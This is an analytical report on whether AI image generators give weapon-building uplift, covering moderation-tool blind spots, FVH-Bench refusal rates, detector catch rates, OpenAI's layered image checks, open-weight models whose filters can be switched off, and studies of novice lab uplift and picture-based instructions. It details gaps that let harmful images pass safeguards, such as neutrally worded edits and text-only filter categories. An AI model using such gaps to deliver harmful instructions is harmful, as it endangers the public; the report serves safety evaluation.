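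Some filters don't check pictures for weapon instructions. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to a free filtering tool for software developers, lists sexual content, violence and self-harm among the categories the tool can detect in pictures. Its two categories for illegal activity, which cover instructions and references to obtaining a weapon, work only on text, and a picture sent without text scores 0 in both. The tool could therefore flag typed instructions but not the same instructions drawn as an infographic. ChatGPT's image generator uses a different monitor, so this gap affects other companies that rely on the free tool. Pictures with instructions can be classified, since the tool's category for self-harm instructions covers images.

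Filters are also better at recognising some subjects than others. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested image editors on 660 pictures, half of them unsafe, with nine standard instructions for each. In the sexual category, OpenAI's editor carried out 60 percent of the edits on safe pictures and 15 percent of those on unsafe ones, so it was reacting to the picture. In the hate category the figures were 66 and 68 percent, and for illegal activity the difference was also close to zero or negative. The researchers attribute the difference between categories to more than a decade of work on detecting nudity.

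The editors' refusals depended much more on the instructions than on the picture. Google's editor refused 87 percent of requests whose wording asked for something harmful, but only 24 percent of neutrally worded requests to edit unsafe pictures. For OpenAI's editor, the figures were 82 and 22 percent. Both were older, cheaper models. OpenAI has since added a check to Images 2.5 that evaluates the uploaded picture and the request together.

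### How often generators refused

FVH-Bench has 669 prompts, which Zhu and colleagues sorted by the way the picture would do harm:

- **Action enablement** helps someone understand, plan or carry out a harmful act.
- **Evidence fabrication** produces false records or credentials.
- **Interface simulation** fakes a conversation or a screen.
- **Authority mimicry** makes a claim seem to come from an institution or expert.
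- **Persuasive packaging** promotes something harmful.

Only the action enablement category covers building instructions. The prompts also span ten risk domains, including medical misinformation (the largest), physical hazards and violence, chemical and biological risks, financial fraud, and hate.

AI agents wrote 750 candidate prompts. Five people reviewed each prompt that passed an automated check, and at least four had to approve it. The writing agent was instructed to replace sensitive details with harmless placeholders, so a prompt could state a dangerous purpose without explaining how to carry it out.

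Eleven generators then received all the prompts. Three AI judges rated each picture from 1 to 5 on how well it matched the request, how fully it showed the harmful content requested, and how usable it looked for the harmful purpose.

| Generator | Requests refused | Match to request | Harmful content shown | Usability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 5.38% | 4.64 | 4.93 | 4.20 |
| Grok Imagine Image 2.0 | 1.05% | 4.57 | 4.76 | 4.18 |
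| GPT Image 1.5 | 3.59% | 4.55 | 4.91 | 4.14 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 2.54% | 4.62 | 4.84 | 4.06 |
| Nano Banana 2 Lite | 2.84% | 4.39 | 4.67 | 3.91 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 1.94% | 4.06 | 4.56 | 3.87 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 2.99% | 4.33 | 4.59 | 3.84 |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | 2.54% | 4.09 | 4.37 | 3.73 |
| Gemini Nano Banana | 2.69% | 4.01 | 3.93 | 3.67 |
| Wan 2.7 Image Pro | 0.90% | 3.79 | 3.83 | 3.53 |
| Wan 2.7 Image | 0.45% | 3.73 | 3.68 | 3.46 |

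The average refusal rate was 2.45 percent. GPT Image 2 refused most often, at 36 of 669 requests, and Wan 2.7 Image refused three. These rates are far below the 80-odd percent that Yang and colleagues found for openly harmful edits. The models and prompts differ, but we would expect this contrast if safeguards react mainly to alarming words.

The placeholders may explain part of the low refusal rate. A diagram with placeholders in place of every instruction wouldn't help anyone build a weapon, so a company could reasonably let its generator draw it. The judges could still give that diagram full marks for showing the harmful content, because the rules for that score accept placeholders that the prompt asked for. The usability rules allow a lower score when placeholders make a picture less useful.

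The results for action-enabling pictures are similar to the rest. Averaged over the generators, the score for harmful content was between 4.50 and 4.63 for every function. Usability varied more. Evidence fabrication had the lowest average, 3.57, so action-enabling pictures scored higher than that, and persuasive packaging averaged 4.09. Zhu and colleagues also chart usability by risk domain, but they discuss the results only for fraud, forgery, health and platform abuse, not for physical hazards or for chemical and biological risks. Those last two domains also cover more than weapons, including dangerous stunts and environmental harm.

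### What the usability score measures

GPT Image 2 scored 4.20 out of 5 for usability. For action-enabling pictures, the judges considered whether a viewer could read the instructions, whether the steps connected, and whether the layout gave guidance beyond naming the topic. The rules barred them from checking whether a dangerous procedure was correct, and Zhu and colleagues say the ratings don't establish that any procedure works.

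A clear but wrong diagram can therefore score well. For example, a knitting chart might have crisp symbols, numbered rows and a complete key, but put the neck shaping ten rows too early. It would look ready to use, and the knitter would discover the mistake only when the sweater didn't fit. GPT Image 2 had the highest usability score but got only about one in ten pictures fully right on the harder of the two correctness benchmarks.

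The benchmark also combines harms from inaccurate information with harms from accurate information. One of its published examples of action enablement is a hospital-style flowchart that is dangerous because it wrongly sends people with possibly serious symptoms home. Weapon instructions mostly help a builder only if they are accurate. We therefore can't judge how much a builder would gain from an average usability score over both kinds of harm.

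People agreed closely with the AI judges. On 300 pictures, the rank correlation between human and AI scores was 0.89 to 0.94, depending on the measure, and the average difference was at most 0.35 points. But the people followed the same rules as the AI judges, so their agreement shows that the AI judges applied the rules consistently, not that the instructions were correct.

Across the 11 generators, those that matched requests best also tended to produce the most usable pictures, with a rank correlation of 0.95. This suggests that functional harm will grow as generators improve, unless safeguards improve too. Some of the correlation arises because legible text and a coherent layout raise both scores. Among action-enabling pictures, layout quality correlated with usability at 0.50 after the researchers adjusted for differences between generators and prompts.

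### Pictures compared with rewritten requests

Zhu and colleagues also compared pictures with text. Five trained raters scored 100 pairs, 20 for each function, and saw the picture and text versions of each pair a week apart. The pictures scored higher on average for all five functions. The gap was largest for fake records and fake screens, as expected, since a fake bank statement is more convincing when it looks real.

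This result shows that raters saw more support for the harmful purpose in the finished picture than in the bare content of the request. It doesn't show that a picture adds to what a chatbot would write, because the text in each pair was only the original request, reworded to stand alone without its visual directions or any added explanation. If the request had been for a knitting chart showing "the main steps for shaping a sleeve", the text version might have said little more than that. An image generator may fill in steps of its own, but a chatbot would do so too, probably at greater length.

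### Whether detectors catch the pictures

Since generators rarely refused, blocking harmful pictures depends largely on the filters that check finished images. Zhu and colleagues tested such filters on 500 pictures that human reviewers had confirmed as harmful and 200 harmless ones in similar formats, such as guides, notices and app screens. The table includes five dedicated safety detectors and two ways of using a general language model as a detector.

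| Detector | What it received | Harmful pictures caught | Harmless pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard v1.2 | Picture | 1.6% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | Picture | 5.6% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Picture | 14.6% | 0% |
| ImageGuard | Picture | 20.4% | 1.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Picture and prompt | 43.0% | 0% |
| Shieldstral | Picture | 44.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 with a general safety policy | Picture | 62.6% | 0% |
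| GPT-5.4 checking each harmful function | Picture | 90.8% | 0% |

ShieldGemma 2 flagged harmful and harmless pictures at almost the same rate, so its flags were practically useless for telling them apart. Llama Guard 4 caught nearly three times as many harmful pictures when it was also given the prompt, which suggests that the prompt often shows a picture's purpose more clearly than the picture does.

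The most successful method breaks the judgment into smaller questions. For action enablement, the model checks whether the picture shows something a viewer could imitate, whether imitating it would really contribute to harm, and whether the picture is organised in a way that helps. If all three are true, it flags the picture, unless the content only warns against the act. Similar checks cover the other four functions. A picture needs 1.57 model calls on average, so the extra computation is modest.

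The 90.8 percent is probably optimistic. The same team designed the detector, defined the five functions and built the benchmark around them, so the detector looked for exactly what the test contained. The harmless pictures were also easy cases, such as everyday guides and notices. A chemistry teacher's safety poster would be a harder test. The detector raised no false alarms, but with only 200 harmless pictures, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5 percent. At that rate, a filter on all of OpenAI's 4 billion images a week would wrongly block 60 million.

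A general language model given a short written policy beat all five dedicated detectors, so their weak results seem to reflect what developers trained them to find rather than a basic limit on what AI can recognise.

### OpenAI's layers of checks

Large developers use more than one filter. In ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI checks the request before it reaches the generator. A second model, which reasons about the company's policies, then checks any text and pictures going into the generator, and the result before the user sees it. For biology, OpenAI also reviews conversations afterwards and can suspend accounts that show a pattern of misuse.

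OpenAI tested these checks with prompts designed to produce pictures that break its rules on any subject, including sex and violence. An AI grader decided whether each picture broke the rules, using the consensus of ten judgments.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the check on the picture | 87.3% | 76.9% |
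| Caught by the check on the prompt | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by at least one check | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |

The filters missed a larger share of the violating pictures in thinking mode, but thinking mode produced fewer of them because OpenAI trained it to turn harmful requests into safe ones. These effects nearly cancel out, so just under 1 percent of all pictures in each mode broke the rules and got past the filters.

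The two checks complement each other well. In standard mode, 27 violating pictures got past both checks, and in thinking mode 58 did. These counts are close to the roughly 20 and 56 we would expect if the checks failed independently. If the checks had missed the same pictures, using both would have been barely better than checking only the picture.

These results are consistent with GPT Image 2's low refusal rate on FVH-Bench. OpenAI counted only pictures that broke its own rules, across a mix of subjects, while Zhu and colleagues counted refusals of requests they considered functionally harmful. A mock certificate full of placeholders might be harmful by their definition but allowed under OpenAI's rules.

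The overall figures could also hide weak performance on diagrams, so the breakdown by subject for Images 2.5 is useful. OpenAI reports the share of adversarial prompts that produced an unsafe picture its filters would have let through. In "Nonviolent & Violent Wrongdoing", the category closest to weapon instructions, the share was 2.86 percent for the Sunburst version and 3.27 percent for Flare, the highest of any category for each model. For sexual content, the shares were 0.52 and 1.04 percent.

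The difference is clearer in the share of unsafe pictures that the filters stopped. For Sunburst, they blocked 10.2 percent of all wrongdoing prompts and let through 2.86 percent, so they caught

$$\frac{10.2}{10.2 + 2.86} \approx 78\%$$

of the unsafe results. The same calculation for sexual content gives more than 99 percent. Filters that are nearly perfect on nudity still missed about one in five unsafe pictures about wrongdoing.

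However, the wrongdoing results are based on small numbers. The percentages are consistent with a set of 245 prompts, which would mean seven unsafe pictures got through for Sunburst, eight for Flare and six for Images 2.0. OpenAI found no significant difference between the models, and it doesn't say how many of the prompts were about weapons or how many of the pictures were diagrams.

OpenAI has a separate monitor for biology, which it tests separately. For Images 2.0, it assembled 772 pictures that fell into its biological risk category and found that the monitor's recall (the share of harmful pictures it catches) and precision (the share of its alarms that are correct) were "comparable" to those of its text monitors. OpenAI didn't publish either figure for pictures. It also didn't say how many harmless pictures it used, which are needed to measure precision. It reported the Images 2.5 result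 in the same words and left out the same information.

### A weak channel with weaker guards

Pictures could matter if the safeguards on them are looser than those on text, even if they convey instructions less well. The number of usable answers someone gets depends on both how many requests the system lets through and how good the answers are.

Suppose people send 1,000 requests for the forbidden sweater pattern to a chatbot and another 1,000 to an image generator. The chatbot lets through 1 percent, and 60 percent of its answers are usable. The image generator lets through 30 percent, but only 10 percent of its charts are usable. The invented figures give

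$$1{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.6 = 6 \qquad\qquad 1{,}000 \times 0.3 \times 0.1 = 30$$

The image generator's answers are one-sixth as likely to be usable as the other system's, but people still get five times as many usable patterns from it because it lets through more requests. If both systems let through 1 percent of requests, the image generator would supply only one usable pattern.

Some evidence suggests that pictures are less guarded than text. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested models that handle both. GPT-5 produced harmful output for 26.4 percent of unsafe requests for a picture and 6.2 percent of unsafe requests for text. Gemini 2.5 had a smaller gap, with 44.0 percent for pictures and 36.4 percent for text. The way GPT-5 refused may help explain the difference. The model itself usually declined requests for text, but its refusals of pictures all came from a system-level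 block, so its own training to refuse seems to have contributed little there.

The text and picture requests came from different scenarios, though, and covered different categories of harm. The judges also assessed whether the output was harmful, not whether it was useful, so a gory scene counts as much as a set of instructions. Harm rates also depend heavily on the test. Janus-Pro, an open model, produced harmful pictures for 64 percent of these requests, but *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found only 34 percent of the model's pictures unsafe in a similar benchmark.

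Researchers have got models to render prohibited text inside images. Using a harmless subject in place of a dangerous one, Aerni and colleagues found that a model that had learned to refuse the subject in text could still produce it as an image.

The argument is weakest where developers have extended their text safeguards to images. If OpenAI's biology monitor performs as well on images as its text monitors do on text, the image generator isn't an easier route to biological help than the chatbot. The argument would then be stronger for other weapons, where the wrongdoing results suggest that OpenAI's filters have more gaps. Nobody appears to have published the most direct test, which would give a company's chatbot and its image generator the same requests for instructions with the normal safeguards on.

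Developers could quickly close much of the gap between image and text safeguards. A filter could transcribe the writing in a finished picture and run a text monitor on it, which would catch most of the information in an infographic. It would be less effective on unlabelled drawings, but those are also less useful to a builder. Looser safeguards on pictures are therefore a fault in particular products, and a single update could fix it in any one of them. They also matter little if the person can get the same instructions elsewhere.

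### Open-weight models

Almost none of these protections remain when a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that define it, for anyone to download. The developer can't check the requests or images of someone who runs the model on their own computer, and it has no account to suspend.

Yang and colleagues compared the online and downloadable versions of one of Alibaba's image editors. The online version blocked 7.2 percent of edits with openly harmful instructions and 62 percent of edits to unsafe sexual pictures. The downloaded version blocked none in either category.

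A developer can ship a filter with the model, but users can switch it off. Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, switched off the external filters when they tested five open generators. They also found that the moderation tools available to websites were usually right when they flagged a picture but missed many harmful ones (high precision, low recall). Websites can only check pictures that someone posts, so they never see a diagram that a person keeps on their own computer.

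Building refusals into the model itself is harder for images than for text. Peng and colleagues found that open models that generate both never explicitly refused an unsafe request for an image. Janus-Pro refused 40 percent of harmful requests for text and none for images. The researchers attribute this to the separate process these models use to generate images, which gives them no ready way to decline. Many of the images were still rated harmless, but the test counts an image as harmless if it fails to show what the prompt described.

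Developers of open models can still leave dangerous material out of the training data, so the model can reproduce less of it. Open language models are a reason to worry less about image generators with weaker safeguards. Someone who can run a language model at home without safeguards doesn't need the same instructions as a picture, unless the picture makes them easier to follow.

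## What a generated picture adds to text a person can already get

Suppose a beginner wants to tie a bowline, a knot that makes a fixed loop at the end of a rope. Sailing manuals explain it in words, many include diagrams, and anyone with a phone can watch a video of someone tying it. An image generator can also draw the knot, but how much the drawing helps depends on which of these other sources the beginner already has.

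The third premise holds that correct content in a generated picture adds little to the text a person can already get. A fair test would compare several groups of beginners. The results in this table are invented:

| What the beginners have | Successes out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Text alone | 40 |
| Text and a generated picture | 70 |
| Text with existing diagrams and videos | 85 |
| All of these | 86 |

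Comparing only the first two groups would show 30 extra successes with the generated picture, while comparing only the last two would show one. The smaller number is normally the right measure of uplift because someone with an internet connection can usually already get the existing diagrams and videos. The larger number matters when no good picture exists or the person can't find one.

### The text baseline

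A lot of text on dangerous subjects is already available. In covert tests, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, got feasible attack plans from four leading chatbots (GAO, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Cawley (2026), in *Google Gemini and Grok handed BBC bomb-making tips*, reported that experts had confirmed the instructions the BBC got from two chatbots worked.

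The testers had to get past safeguards, so this text isn't available to everyone who asks. A generated picture adds less for people who can already get the text than for people who can't.

GAO also found that the information wasn't new, but that the chatbots had turned it into plans within hours rather than weeks or months. This is a problem for a simple version of the third premise, that public information is no help at all, because collecting scattered facts and putting them in order can save a person a great deal of work. But a chatbot can do that work without drawing anything, so an image generator adds little of this help if the person also has the chatbot.

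Generated pictures improve when a language model rewrites the prompts, which suggests that they often depend on a written answer the user could read instead. FVH-Bench's raters scored pictures higher than text, but that text wasn't a chatbot's full reply. A picture can still present instructions more clearly, which may matter to someone following them with a rope in hand.

### Novices with language models in a laboratory

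Good text doesn't guarantee success at a practical task. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial so far of whether language models help novices in a biology laboratory, which the nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, including YouTube, but no language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

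The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff told them what to achieve but not how to do it, so they had to find methods and choose materials themselves. The tasks used harmless materials and modelled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

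| Task | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling pieces of DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring the amount of RNA in a sample | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five people in the internet group and four in the language model group completed all three core tasks, an uplift ratio of 0.79. Because so few people succeeded, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12 percent without language models and 27 percent with them.

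The language models did seem to help with parts of the work. Participants who had them were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and they grew cells successfully about six days earlier on average. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that the models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after low success rates weakened the planned one, so it deserves less weight than one specified in advance.

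The participants also differed a lot in ability. In the internet group, 18 percent succeeded at assembling DNA and 12 percent at producing the virus, which they could attempt only after growing cells. If success at these two tasks had been unrelated, about 2 percent of the group would have completed all three core tasks. In fact 6.6 percent did, so the same few people tended to succeed at both. An average over all novices is therefore a poor guide to how much a generated picture would help one of these more capable people.

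METR (2026), which evaluates AI models and helped run the trial, describes the result as a snapshot of mid-2025. Models have improved a lot since then. METR also warns that such trials may understate what AI can do, because many participants are slow to learn how to use it well. In this trial, 40 percent of the people with language models never uploaded an image.

The most interesting result for image generators is that both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration may be better than text for teaching people to keep cells free of contamination, or to judge by eye whether the cells are healthy. The participants' opinions don't show how much the videos improved their results, because both groups could watch them and the trial had no comparison group without videos.

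Language models help novices far more with tasks done entirely on a computer than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang 2026) reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on such computer tasks as novices with only the internet. They also did better than experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. Part of the contrast with Active Site's laboratory result may come from differences in the tasks and measures. Still, a plausible explanation is that missing information was the main obstacle on the computer and only one of several in the laboratory.

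If the laboratory novices didn't need more information, an infographic that repeats a chatbot's answer wouldn't have helped them much either. But a good picture might have helped in a way that more text couldn't if they needed to see how to do something.

(Uplift in a laboratory also doesn't translate directly into risk. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future version of the trial with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.)

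### Assembling objects from text, pictures or both

Psychologists have directly tested whether pictures help people who already have the same instructions in words. Stone and Glock (1980), in *How Do Young Adults Read Directions With and Without Pictures*, had 90 Cornell University students build a model loading cart from a children's construction kit. The parts gave little indication of how to build it. In a pilot, ten students tried without directions, and none made anything like the cart.

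One group of students had written directions, another had line drawings, and a third had both. The researchers designed the drawings to match the text step by step, so the third group got no extra information. Cameras recorded where the students looked and what they built.

| Directions | Students | Average uncorrected errors |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 31 | 2.54 |
| Drawings | 29 | 3.34 |
| Text and drawings | 30 | 0.60 |

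Adding drawings to the text cut errors by about three-quarters. The difference in errors between drawings alone and text alone was small and could be chance. The drawings mainly helped students avoid attaching a part in the right place but facing the wrong way. Students with both formats spent an average of 309 seconds on the text and 66 seconds on the drawings, which they checked 36 times for less than two seconds each.

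This result seriously challenges the third premise, because the students already had all the content in words and correct drawings still made a large difference. However, the experiment used only one simple object and a group of university students, and the text-only group took part later than the other two. A picture's effect on building a cart from a kit may also be a poor guide to its effect on work that requires cutting, measuring or chemistry.

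The researchers also used good drawings, which they based on the kit maker's own and tested on students first. The drawings helped with the orientation of each part, so a generated set would have to get that right. Image generators still have trouble with left and right and with 3D reasoning, so their pictures might be worst at showing orientation, which is what makes pictures useful.

A rough calculation shows how accurate the generated drawings would have to be. Suppose a correct set brings the average down to 0.60 errors, as the real drawings did, while a set with mistakes leaves the builder with 5 (an invented figure). If a share $q$ of the generated sets is correct, the average is

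$$0.60q + 5(1 - q)$$

This is lower than the 2.54 errors for text alone only if $q$ is above about 0.56. Estimates for a ten-panel nest box guide ranged from 3 to 76 percent, depending on the assumptions, so generated drawings could help or hurt. For someone who already has the maker's drawings, even a perfect generated set would only match them.

Later experiments by the same group complicate the result. Glock, Bieger and colleagues (1984), in *Understanding Picture-Text Instructions*, summarise a study in which George Bieger and Marvin Glock moved different kinds of information between the text and the pictures:

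| Information | Effect of putting it in pictures instead of text |
|---|---|
| Spatial (where parts go and how they face) | Much faster assembly, but more errors |
| Contextual (how a step fits into the whole) | Much faster assembly and slightly fewer errors |
| Operational (what action to take) | No difference |

The two experiments may be consistent, even though spatial information in pictures led to more errors in the later one. In the loading cart experiment, the most accurate students had the spatial information in both text and pictures and could check one against the other. In the later study, people who got it only from a picture may have glanced at it and started building, while those who had to read it took longer and were more careful. If so, pictures work best as a supplement to text, which is how someone with a chatbot and an image generator would probably use them.

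The content of instructions matters as well as their form. Schorr and Glock (1983), in *Comprehending Procedural Instructions*, found that people made fewer uncorrected errors when instructions explained each action explicitly, whether the instructions used text, pictures or both. If an infographic leaves out how to do a step, looking clear won't make up for it. A person with a chatbot can ask for the missing explanation.

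In that study of 68 participants, Glock and colleagues also report that people who noticed their mistakes quickly left fewer of them uncorrected and took no longer overall. People who checked their work carefully also left fewer errors but were slower. Some builders would therefore catch a visible mistake caused by a faulty diagram.

Existing pictures can also be bad, so a generated one could be an improvement. In 2004, Julie Heiser, Maneesh Agrawala, Barbara Tversky and colleagues published a program that drew furniture assembly instructions using principles they had learned from experiments with people. Compared with factory instructions and ones designed by hand, the program's instructions reduced assembly time by an average of 35 percent and errors by 50 percent. But the program started from an exact 3D model of every part, while an image generator working from a written request has to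 infer the parts' shapes.

### Skills that documents don't convey

Text and pictures both leave out some of the tacit knowledge a builder needs. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice or demonstration and that documents convey poorly. For example, someone who ties knots every day can feel when a bowline has tightened properly, but would struggle to describe that feeling to a beginner.

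The sociologist Harry Collins made the idea well known with a 1974 study of laboratories trying to copy a new type of gas laser. None got one working from published papers alone. The laboratories that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one, and even that didn't guarantee success. One obstacle was that a wire between two components had to be short. The early builders didn't know its length mattered, so their papers didn't mention it.

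Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied the idea to nuclear weapons in 1995. They interviewed designers and argued that the work relies on judgment people learn from experienced colleagues. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, some of the skill would disappear even if every document survived, and a later generation would have to reinvent it.

These studies can be read as strong evidence that generated pictures help little with difficult projects. Trained physicists couldn't copy a laser from papers written by its builders, so a novice with an infographic should do worse. The argument is weak for easy projects. Most people can build a bookshelf from a leaflet, and a simple weapon may require much less tacit knowledge than a nuclear weapon or a new laser.

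The other reading is that visual material conveys some of what text leaves out. A photograph of a working laser would have shown the short wire, even if neither the photographer nor the builder knew that it mattered. Active Site's results give this reading some support. More than half of the novices who had only the internet learned to grow cells, a skill that people traditionally learn from a mentor. Hong and colleagues had expected fewer to succeed. The trial doesn't show how much videos contributed to the novices' success, but the participants valued them more than any other resource.

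It is unclear how far this second reading applies to generated pictures. A photograph of a working laser shows a short wire because the person who built it used one. In a generated picture of the same laser, the wire is whatever length looks convincing. That length might be right, because the generator learned from photographs of real equipment and models can draw some details that they can't describe. But the picture would only help a builder who doesn't already know that the length matters, and that builder would have no reason to check whether it is right.

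Videos also show movement, timing and force better than a still picture. A video of someone tying a bowline shows which hand holds the loop while the other passes the rope through, and the viewer can watch it again at half speed. Six generated panels could show the main positions, but a beginner would have to work out the movements between them.

A teacher who watches the learner can do even more. Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* describes LabOS, a system that guides people through lab work. After a week of LabOS training, junior scientists got results in one procedure that Le Cong, one of the system's developers, couldn't tell from an expert's. This is one developer's account of one procedure, and junior scientists aren't complete novices. It is also evidence about guidance during the work, which a generated diagram doesn't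 provide.

### When no good picture exists

A generated picture can add the most where pictures and videos are scarce. Beginners can already find the pictures and videos they need to tie a bowline online, but a correct drawing could help a lot with an obscure knot that appears only in an old book without illustrations.

But the generator would have to infer the shape of the obscure knot, as it would the hidden gears of a clock, while it can recall or look up a bowline. So a generated picture is probably least accurate where it would be most useful. None of the studies above measured this trade-off, and there could be exceptions, such as a simple object with a clear written description but no published drawing.

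Another possible advantage of generated pictures is that a user can ask for changes. A left-handed beginner could request the bowline in mirror image, drawn from the viewpoint of the person tying it, with labels in Welsh. Few existing diagrams would meet all three requirements. Such changes might help a user succeed who would otherwise fail because they can't read the available text or can't picture what it describes.

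Researchers could measure what generated pictures add by giving people a harmless task, such as tying a knot or assembling furniture. Everyone would get the same text, diagrams and videos, and half would also get an image generator. If the generator raised the success rate from 60 to 80 percent, a trial with about 80 people in each group would probably detect the difference. Detecting a rise from 60 to 65 percent would take nearly 1,500 people in each group, so a trial of ordinary size could rule out a large benefit but not a small one. METR puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, but this trial wouldn't need a laboratory.

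### Records of misuse

Another possible test is whether anyone has built a weapon with the help of a generated picture. The best-known ways to misuse image generators are impersonating people, making sexual images of them without their consent, and producing propaganda. All three cause harm through the picture itself and usually work only if other people see it, so victims can complain, and journalists and researchers can collect examples.

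An instructional picture, by contrast, can be useful even if only the builder ever sees it. Its use would become known only if the build came to the attention of the authorities and investigators recovered the picture and recognised it as AI output. Investigators do sometimes find evidence of chatbot use. In January 2025, Las Vegas police said that the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel had used ChatGPT in his planning. But that was text, and a company's chat logs won't contain a picture that someone made with an open model on their own computer.

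A generated diagram on a suspect's computer also wouldn't prove that the suspect relied on it to build the weapon. The suspect might have had a video of the same procedure, or might have ignored the diagram because it was wrong. To show that the diagram made a difference, investigators would need evidence that the suspect had failed without it or couldn't have found the same help elsewhere. Few criminal cases would produce such evidence, since prosecutors don't need it for a conviction.

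A lack of known cases would therefore prove little. Suppose generated pictures played an essential part in 5 percent of illegal builds, and investigators examined 20 builds. Even if they never missed such a picture, the chance of finding none would be

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

If they recognised only half of the pictures, the chance would rise to about 60 percent. Image generators that can draw mostly correct diagrams have also existed only since late 2025, which leaves little time for someone to use one, get caught and appear in a published record. An absence of cases would be evidence against generated pictures already playing a part in most such builds, but it couldn't show whether they have a small effect or none.

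## Photographs as input and design files as output

Generated pictures may be a weak source of building instructions compared with text from a chatbot or with two other uses of AI that go beyond text. An AI can look at photographs of a person's work, or it can write design files that a machine can use.

Suppose a beginner is building a desk lamp with a hinged arm held up by a spring. A generated diagram can show where the spring goes. If the arm sags, the beginner can send a photograph to a chatbot, which may detect that the spring is on the wrong side of the hinge. A 3D printer could make the hinge from a design file, so the beginner wouldn't have to read any dimensions.

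### Feedback on a person's own work

A diagram is the same for every reader, so the builder with the sagging lamp has to spot how it differs from the drawing, decide whether the difference matters and work out a repair. Beginners are bad at all of this, and may not be able to describe the fault either. "The arm won't stay up" could mean a weak spring, a loose bolt or a misplaced hook. A photograph could show which, even if the beginner has never heard of any of them.

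Some invented numbers show how much this could help. Suppose the lamp takes ten steps and the beginner gets each one right 90 percent of the time. If the chatbot sees a photograph after every step and gets half of the mistakes corrected, the success rate per step rises to 95 percent. The chances of a working lamp without and with the photographs are

$$0.90^{10} \approx 0.35 \qquad\qquad 0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

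Bad advice can cancel most of the gain. If the chatbot's advice also leads the beginner to spoil 5 percent of the steps they had done correctly, the success rate per step is $0.90 \times 0.95 + 0.10 \times 0.5 = 0.905$, and the chance of a working lamp drops back to 37 percent. The value of feedback therefore depends on how well AI models interpret photographs of real work. Much of the evidence on this comes from biology laboratories.

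### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures how well people and AI models solve practical problems in virology laboratories. The biosecurity group SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published it in 2025. According to SecureBio, it has 322 questions, focuses on working out why experiments went wrong, and excludes openly hazardous material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a newer AI model, reports a total of 279 questions, of which 172 (62 percent) need an image.

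The scores look low partly because the marking is strict. In the multiple-response format, a model has to select all the correct answers to a question. Randomly accepting or rejecting each of five options would give the right answer only about 3 percent of the time. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* notes that the human experts could use the internet and answered questions in their own specialities.

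| Who took the test | Score | Experts outperformed |
|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists (average) | 22.1% | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| OpenAI o3 | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5, before release (April 2026) | 52.0% | All |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 54% | Not given |
| Grok 4.6 (August 2026) | 67.4% | Not given |

The first three scores come from SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. SecureBio also tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biological content filter off, and its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives the next result. The last score comes from SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*. SpaceXAI ran that test itself, without its usual safeguards, and may have used different settings, so the 13-point gap between Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol is weak evidence that Grok is better. The rise from o3 to GPT-5.6 Sol is more reliable because SecureBio reported all three OpenAI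 scores.

Developers draw different conclusions from such scores. OpenAI treats GPT-5.6 Sol as High capability in biology. SpaceXAI reports a higher VCT score for Grok 4.6 but places the model below the company's safety thresholds for dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both beneficial and harmful uses). It concludes that the model offers limited additional help to someone who already has training.

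A VCT score doesn't always include photographs. Beam's developers, for example, used only the text questions and warn that their results shouldn't be taken as performance on the full test. Even the full test is easier than real use in one way, because an expert has already chosen a useful image and asked a sensible question about it. A beginner might photograph the wrong thing. A model that scores 54 percent also gets nearly half of the questions wrong, and a novice may not be able to tell which answers are wrong.

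### Photographs from a novice's point of view

The UK AI Security Institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* comes closer to a beginner's situation. The institute, a government body that tests AI models, wrote questions about problems a novice would meet while following a laboratory procedure, such as interpreting a reading from test equipment. Each question combines images with text worded as a novice would ask for help.

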